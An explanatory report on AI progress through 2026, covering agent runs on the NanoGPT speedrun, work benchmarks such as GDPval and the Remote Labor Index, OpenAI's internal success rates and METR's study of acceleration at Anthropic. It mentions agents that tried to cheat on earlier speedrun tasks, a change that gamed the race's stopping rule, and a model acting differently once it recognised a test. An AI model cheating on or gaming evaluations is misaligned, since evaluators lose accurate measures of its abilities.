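### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

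METR (2026) classified the first 77 records. The early ones mostly applied already published techniques, while a third of those after January 2025 introduced new ideas. One early record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that Moonshot AI later used to train its much larger model Kimi K2. AI agents shared the credit for four records, all of which METR classified as shallow or moderate. One of the agents noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding much from four cases, since a random handful of recent human records would look similar.

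In July, METR (2026) ran its own agents on the problem. Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, each started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and the chips for its experiments. METR put the timer and the loss calculation out of the agents' reach, because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

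Training times vary from run to run, so a change can look like an improvement by chance. METR therefore reran each of the agents' claimed improvements at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 achieved one of about 1%.

### The expenditure horizon

To judge whether 1.5% is a good result for the money, METR compares it with what people achieve on the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. METR defines it formally as

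expenditure horizon = the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x)

where x is the money spent, A(x) the agent's improvement and H(x) the human's. Below that budget the agent is usually the better buy, and above it the human is. Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure counts the size of a gain instead of only a pass or fail.

METR estimated H(x), the percentage speed-up a person would achieve with x dollars of work, from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's analysis of the code changes. Each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. If progress is steady, H(x) = x / 2,500. Opus 4.8 reached its horizon at $3,300, where its speed-up matched the human estimate of about 1.3%. It improved little after that, reaching 1.5% at $10,000, compared with an estimated 4% for a person.

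| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified speed-up | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Human cost of the same speed-up | about $3,750 | about $2,500 |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if a human 1% costs $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if a human 1% costs $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, leaving speed-ups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Others were brittle. One stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, which helps only in this race.

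METR explains the flat curves by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, so running it again doesn't produce more. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher. If this is right, giving the same agent a bigger budget would help little, and the next gain would have to come from a better model.

### How far the study can be trusted

The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is probably too low. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about the speedrun. That is about 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, compared with the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records they discussed. Including those hours would roughly double the cost of human progress and make the agents look better. METR also ignored the modest amounts that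 contributors spent on computing, although it counted the chips for the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs.

METR also tested each model on only one project, which was very small by the standards of commercial training. The agents started from record 78, which already contained improvements found by AI, so some of the easy ones were no longer available. When METR started agents from a 2024 record instead, Opus 4.7 applied later records from memory.

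The study measured agents working alone, whereas laboratories mostly use them alongside researchers. METR expects researchers and agents, sensibly combined, to do better than either alone, though one of its earlier studies found that people could do worse with AI help. The horizon will also stop working as a measure if agents ever beat people at every budget, because the two curves would never cross.

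### Gains depend on the starting point

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 suggest that the small gains on NanoGPT have much to do with how well tuned the program already was. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asked 16 coding agents to speed up 32 programs, starting from an ordinary baseline. Two Claude agents each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs, and the other 14 agents each did so for 8 to 17.

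*GPUPhysBench* (2026) instead compared agents' physics simulations with programs that experts wrote for the same chips. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced correct programs for all 50 tasks. Opus 5 came within 10% of the expert's speed on 22% of the tasks and Sol on 16%, but none of the six agents was 5% faster than the expert on any task.

The puzzle and contest scores of early 2026 are compatible with the NanoGPT result, although the scores could suggest that AI would soon speed up its own development and the NanoGPT result that it couldn't. ARC puzzles and contest problems have known solutions, and an automatic check confirms when the model has found one. In a well-tuned program like the NanoGPT one, the remaining improvements are small, and both people and agents can easily confuse them with noise. METR equates the agents' 1–1.5% improvement on NanoGPT with one or two human records.

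Small gains on NanoGPT are therefore poor evidence of a scaling wall. The comparison between models is more useful, and it is evidence against one, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gain in METR's runs, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. The runs did show that autonomous optimisation was contributing little to this kind of research, at least up to the models of spring 2026.

### Later runs with newer models

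METR's July study left out Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect, which sells computing capacity, included all three in its August study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It ran 18 models without internet access on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

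Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, Opus 4.8 39.4%, Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. Fable 5 also ran the longest, almost nine days compared with three for Opus 4.8, but it was already ahead after 24 hours, having closed 41% of the gap when Opus 4.8 had closed 16%. Two runs of the same model could differ by 54 steps at 24 hours, about 8% of the gap, so the ranking is reliable only where the differences are large.

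These percentages measure how much of people's earlier progress a model could recover, so they can't be compared with METR's 1.5%. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Almost every model arrived at similar ideas, and the best ones got further by experimenting more carefully. They repeated tests that had borderline results, dropped changes that had stopped helping and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

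An earlier experiment on the same track comes closer to METR's question. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus 4.7 cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. By August, the human claim of 2,600 steps had far surpassed that, though AI may have helped there too.

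Other results conflict. Intology, an AI research company, gave agents 2.7 days on a similar task, and Prime Intellect reports that they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. But PulseAugur's *OpenAI AI agent wins hiring competition; Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5*, an automated news summary, reports that an autonomous agent beat the human entrants in Parameter Golf, OpenAI's 44-day contest to build the best very small language model. If the report is right, the win may again reflect the starting point, since a new contest leaves far more to improve than a record that has already had two years of speedrunning. To find out whether the newest models can improve on the current record, METR would have to start them from it and check the gains as strictly as it did in July.

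## Professional work on test tasks and on the job

A program can score a speedrun or a maths answer, but most paid work has to satisfy a person, such as a client reviewing a floor plan or a manager reviewing a report. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 therefore use human judges to compare a model's work with a professional's.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on the work of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. The model receives a brief with any files it needs and returns a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. An expert in the same occupation compares this with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which, and rates it better, worse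 or equally good. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

When GDPval appeared, the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons with experts. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the odds of a win or tie doubled in three months. By May the best score was about 85%, according to Every (2026), an online publication about technology. Every also describes this as a jump from the low single digits a year earlier, but that doesn't fit Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that the best models of October 2025 were already approaching the experts.

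These scores were the strongest sign in early 2026 that progress extended beyond code and mathematics. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs, using GDPval as its example while praising how carefully the experts had built the tasks. One limitation is that someone has already decided what needs doing, written the brief and collected the files, which in many jobs is the harder part of the work.

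The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. A typical project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. The agent gets the brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated only if the graders think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

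When the RLI launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six. In early 2026 people could therefore cite the RLI as evidence that models barely did professional work, or GDPval as evidence that they nearly matched professionals. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly passed on 41.3%, about 99 projects, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and the smaller Claude Opus 5.5. In a review of Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz cites this gain as proof that the model can handle previously impossible tasks.

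An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any one of them is bad. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of such projects. At 85.5% it completes about 21%, and at 91.5% about 41%. Real projects don't divide this neatly, but the RLI's low scores in early 2026 were poor evidence of a wall because agents could improve a great deal on parts of the work before the score moved.

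### AutomationBench

Shepard and Salimans (2026) work at Zapier and based the tasks in *AutomationBench* on how the company's customers connect office applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find out which commands each application accepts, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. A program, instead of a human judge, then checks only whether the right data ended up in the right places.

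*AssetForge* (2026) describes a version with 600 public tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. An agent may respond at most 50 times per task and gets credit only for complete success.

Shepard and Salimans reported in April that the best models scored below 10%. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and Astra at 41.4%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If the versions are comparable, the odds of success rose more than tenfold in seven months.

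Part of that rise may come from training on similar tasks. A program can check every answer, so the format suits RL, and *AssetForge* describes a method for generating business-automation tasks to train agents on. It reports no overlap between its training tasks and the 600 public ones, but a model can get better at a format without seeing the questions. Mowshowitz also says the increase from 42.5%, the previous best for a Claude model, to 51.4% came essentially from higher spending.

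| Test | Who or what decides | Early 2026 or before | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | experts compare with a professional's work | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | no score on the same scale |
| Remote Labor Index | people compare with a freelancer's delivery | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| AutomationBench | program checks the final data | below 10% (April 2026) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
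| Legal Agent Benchmark | – | – | 8.6% (Astra) |

GDPval has no figure for November because the launch comparisons used GDPval-AA, a version that ranks models against one another on an Elo scale. Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 scored twice as high on RLI. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 keeps its lead on tests where a judge assesses the finished product. A model can therefore be better at completing difficult projects without producing documents that a judge prefers.

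Legal work looks least advanced. Fable 5.2 raised Anthropic's score on the Legal Agent Benchmark only from 6.4% to 7.2%. This might be a plateau, but a 0.8-point difference between two models released within two months of each other can't show a trend, and scores on the RLI and AutomationBench also began in single digits.

Business simulations have a different fault, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises the test. Andon Labs's Vending-Bench asks a model to run a vending business for a simulated year. Fable 5.2 did badly, partly because it recognised the test and suspected that customer complaints and supplier failures were traps. It placed small orders without bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its stock. It is unknown whether it would be as suspicious of real customers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could run a business.

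### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

People wrote or collected all these tasks for a test. Since September 2026 OpenAI has also published how often its agents succeed at requests its researchers make in their ordinary work.

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks between January and July, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. The report left out tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain, and the trend chart left out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

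In the 18 November update, which covers March to October, estimated success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

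Success also varied with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Estimated autonomous success |
|---|---|
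| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The low scores for writing code are surprising, since coding is where RL works best and benchmarks rose fastest. Task length may explain some of this, because answering a question usually takes less time than building a serving system. The standard also differs, because a message that reads well is probably good enough, while code for OpenAI's serving systems has to work with a large private codebase that no public benchmark resembles.

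OpenAI's staff still valued the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people in the research organisation, the median answer to a hypothetical question was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if using it takes little time or money and its failures are easy to spot. TechRadar's account suggests that these failures often aren't, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct.

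Google DeepMind published a very similar chart in September with Gemini 4 Argon, its new leading model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam attacks the benchmarks most directly in his November 2026 essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He reads the laboratories' charts at an 80% success rate, which Google's agents reach on tasks of about 9 minutes and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to account for tool failures and for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give agents.

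He compares these with 80% time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at five points per doubling. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, which implies roughly nine and six hours. By the same comparison, the original AI 2027 forecast, a scenario of runaway AI progress published in 2025, was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so the gap is widening.

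Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, blames the selection of benchmark tasks. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out the messier work that takes up much of the working day. Naam expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, so he isn't arguing for a scaling wall. He doubts only that AI improving itself will make progress explode.

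The two kinds of horizon are timed differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that METR timed people who knew the field but not the particular task. Someone who already works on the project can be much faster, and Naam acknowledges that the difference may be as large as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, a job that METR would count as 160 minutes might appear in OpenAI's data as 16. Allowing for the full tenfold difference reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

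The extrapolation explains another part of the gap. On METR's own chart, Claude Mythos Preview has a four-hour horizon, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so converting later models' ECI scores into hours adds a further factor of about two. Some of that factor is probably real, because the models improved after the spring. Still, comparing the direct measurement with OpenAI's figure and allowing for the tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of only 1.5. The existing data are consistent with anything from near agreement to a thirtyfold gap. OpenAI could narrow this range by timing some of its researchers on a sample of the same tasks done by hand.

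### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the trend. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope k, so two success rates at each date are enough to solve for them. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope k | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
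| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's figure, partly by luck, because this calculation extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes and omits his adjustment. The result supports his claim that reliability has improved slowly. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. ECI, as OpenAI tracks it internally, has been rising by 16.4 points a year, which by the five-point rule would lengthen horizons 3.8-fold over the same seven months. The gap is therefore widening quickly at 80% and much more slowly at 50%.

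The difference arises because agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. Some of the flattening may come from failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests failed at any length because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke, October's success rates on the remaining requests would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would be 33 minutes instead of 16. Bad requests could therefore halve the measured 80% horizon, which is consistent with Naam's judgment that adjusting for them doesn't change his conclusions much.

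Errors in the estimated lengths would also flatten the curve. If the classifier puts some five-hour tasks in a group meant for half-hour ones, success in that group falls, and the 80% horizon falls with it. METR's timed tasks are less affected. The classifier's accuracy matters more for Naam's argument than the ambiguous requests do, and OpenAI would have to compare the estimates with real working times to measure it.

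METR's agents work alone, whereas OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting those successes overstates what agents can do by themselves. OpenAI's November figures describe agents working on their own, but the company changed its method between the two reports, so the two series can't be joined. The November series uses a single method from March to October, but seven months is a short period in which to establish a trend.

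An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that the people METR timed completed only about half of the one-hour tasks. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed at the same requests within the estimated time, so the laboratories' charts don't show how far agents are behind people.

Naam's evidence shows that a nine-hour horizon at 80% reliability on the benchmark charts doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a day's work and expect a good result four times out of five. His figure of 33 or 41 is much less certain, and success rates doubled between March and October, which doesn't support the idea of a scaling wall.

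### Research that agents couldn't finish

A small experiment shows how an agent can fail on the job despite doing well on tests. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team led from Princeton University gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in computing credits and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

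The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results on poor or synthetic data. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to existing findings. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unused, so more computing time alone would not have helped.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment is still useful because its questions had no answer online and no program could check the results. It suggests that AI's weak point in mid-2026 was judging which idea to pursue. OpenAI's researchers had a similar impression in November. According to Infobae, post-training and safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6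 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pre-training researchers had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent.

### Code written and software shipped

Field studies of software companies measure what happens when agents succeed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague usually checks before they join the shared code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them.

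The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests the team submitted in the early period, about 11 of them without human review, it later submitted 310, about 99 of them without human review. About 88 of the 210 additional pull requests therefore had no human review.

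AI-written pull requests were larger than others but merged at the same rate. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and drew 9% more comments. The merge rate is a weak test of quality when the company is under instructions to ship more and has begun approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around its reviewers, without making them faster.

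Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared their activity before and after. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Software releases rose by only about 30%.

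Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which a product needs both AI and human effort and the scarcer one limits the output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more AI work makes up for a shortage of human work only poorly. A simple version with that elasticity is

output = (a × AI^−3 + (1 − a) × human^−3)^(−1/3)

where a is the weight on AI-assisted work. If human effort stays at 1 and AI-assisted work rises from 1 to 2.8, output grows by 30% when a is about 0.57. With the same weight, unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output by only 33%. On this model, most of the possible gain has already arrived, and the next improvement has to come from testing, review or deciding what to build.

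The model's result is less pessimistic than it looks, because the model holds human effort constant. A company could move programmers from writing code to reviewing it, or use agents for parts of the work that people now do. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total use. Total use may be a poor measure of improvements in software, since people have limited time for apps however good they are.

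Earlier tools had a smaller effect. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) examined over 30 million GitHub commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. The 3.6% isn't comparable with the 180%, which describes developers who adopted the newest agents. But both studies found that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much more software people get.

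### A wall, a lag or a fault of measurement

Evidence up to November 2026 shows no scaling wall in professional work. OpenAI's internal success rates doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks, and the best RLI score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Much of Naam's thirtyfold gap comes from measurement, because the benchmarks and the laboratories' charts count human time differently. The slow growth in released software looks more like a lag than a wall, since companies can generate code faster than they can review it.

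A lag may not close by itself. Responding to Anthropic's data on its own AI research, Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that delegating tasks to AI doesn't automate the process they belong to. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, and people to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. People would then remain a bottleneck even if a model did every specified task perfectly. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, but engineers are still needed and the benefit to users remains unclear.

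The RLI counts against a strict version of this argument. To complete one of its projects, an agent has to do everything between reading the brief and handing over the files, including steps nobody wrote down, and Fable 5.2 did so about 99 times. But a client had already decided what to commission, and the graders could compare the agent's work with a freelancer's finished version. Most projects inside a company start without either.

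## Whether the overall pace of progress has changed

Each benchmark described so far covers one kind of work, and most became too easy for the best models within a year or two. To judge whether overall AI progress has sped up or slowed down, researchers need a measure that combines many kinds of task and stays useful longer than any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a measure, and most arguments in 2026 about the pace of progress relied on it or on Anthropic's version of it.

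### How the index puts models on one scale

ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and a model doesn't need a score on every one. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the second test is, so Epoch can compare the old and new models even though they took different tests. Epoch uses overlaps like this to estimate the relative difficulty of all the benchmarks, and gives higher scores to models that do better on the harder ones.

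Epoch AI also converts an ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark, using a logistic curve. The curve can be written as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ECI − d)))

where d is the ECI at which a model should score 50% on that benchmark, and a is the steepness of the curve. Under this formula, each extra point of ECI multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, e^a. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore means that the odds on any one benchmark keep multiplying at a constant rate, and the line doesn't have to bend as scores approach 100%.

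Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, scored 8% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, scored 19%. The odds of a right answer rose 2.7-fold over about three points, or roughly 37% a point. This estimate is rough because it relies on two small models from one company, and other benchmarks have different slopes.

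### The trend up to September 2026

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% time horizon, the horizon would double every four months at the newer rate. A later Epoch estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

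| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 (outside estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The score rose unevenly. It gained 7.7 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, a rate of under 12 points a year, which may partly explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. It gained 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or nearly 16 a year. Even the slower of these rates was higher than the rate before April 2024.

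Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a change of pace more formally. It fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises more and more steeply, and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The index had started to climb faster several months before the talk of a wall in late 2024.

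### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

In spring 2026, debate shifted to whether progress was speeding up again. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months.

Anthropic calculated that if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, growth sped up by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it started with Opus 4.6, growth sped up by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The larger estimate relies on very few models after the trend changed, so one exceptional release could produce it.

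Outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's scale, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* That was almost exactly on trend, since a gain of 15 points a year from GPT-5's 150 gives 160 by April. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index and Epoch's gave different results because Anthropic's had more coding and agentic tasks and Epoch's gave more weight to hard mathematics. A reader pointed out that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own data. The results differed because the comparisons did. Mythos Preview was a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier models, but it was about what the trend predicted for the best model from any company.

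Todd thinks one of the likelier explanations is that Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, was catching up. Another is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger, and no company can repeat an increase like that every two months.

Todd also considered whether models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that would let an agent that can work for weeks keep going for months. Another reader doubted this because junior programmers who can deliver a feature over several weeks don't automatically become good at directing a project that lasts years.

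The last possible explanation for the jump was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. In an informal poll, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, compared with about twice for Opus 4.6 in February. Todd didn't trust these figures, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, too little to explain the jump.

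Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and listed what to watch. The first item was METR's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours for Mythos Preview if it followed Anthropic's index. METR's chart later showed about four hours, less than he expected but still four times his figure for Opus 4.6, or two doublings in about two months. Another item was whether the next big models would be above trend on ECI. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. Astra scored 167 in September, six points above the estimate for Mythos Preview, which is a rate of about 14 points a year. Mythos Preview was probably a real jump in agentic work, but the best public models didn't start improving faster after it.

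### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public models don't show what a company has built but not released. METR examined both released and unreleased models at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

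METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

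| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and whose training runs finished between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could still support the claim that Mythos Preview was a single step up and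 progress then returned to its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. They also show that the jump Todd asked about has lasted, at least for Anthropic.

The evidence is weakest when Anthropic is compared with other companies. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 partly reflects Anthropic catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case a comparison across companies could understate its progress. Some choices of analysis lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. But no published estimate shows the slowdown at Anthropic that a scaling wall would require.

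### Hidden evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

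Anthropic's own public statements were more cautious than METR's, although a company about to sell shares to the public might want an outsider to report rapid progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of acceleration just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

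Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

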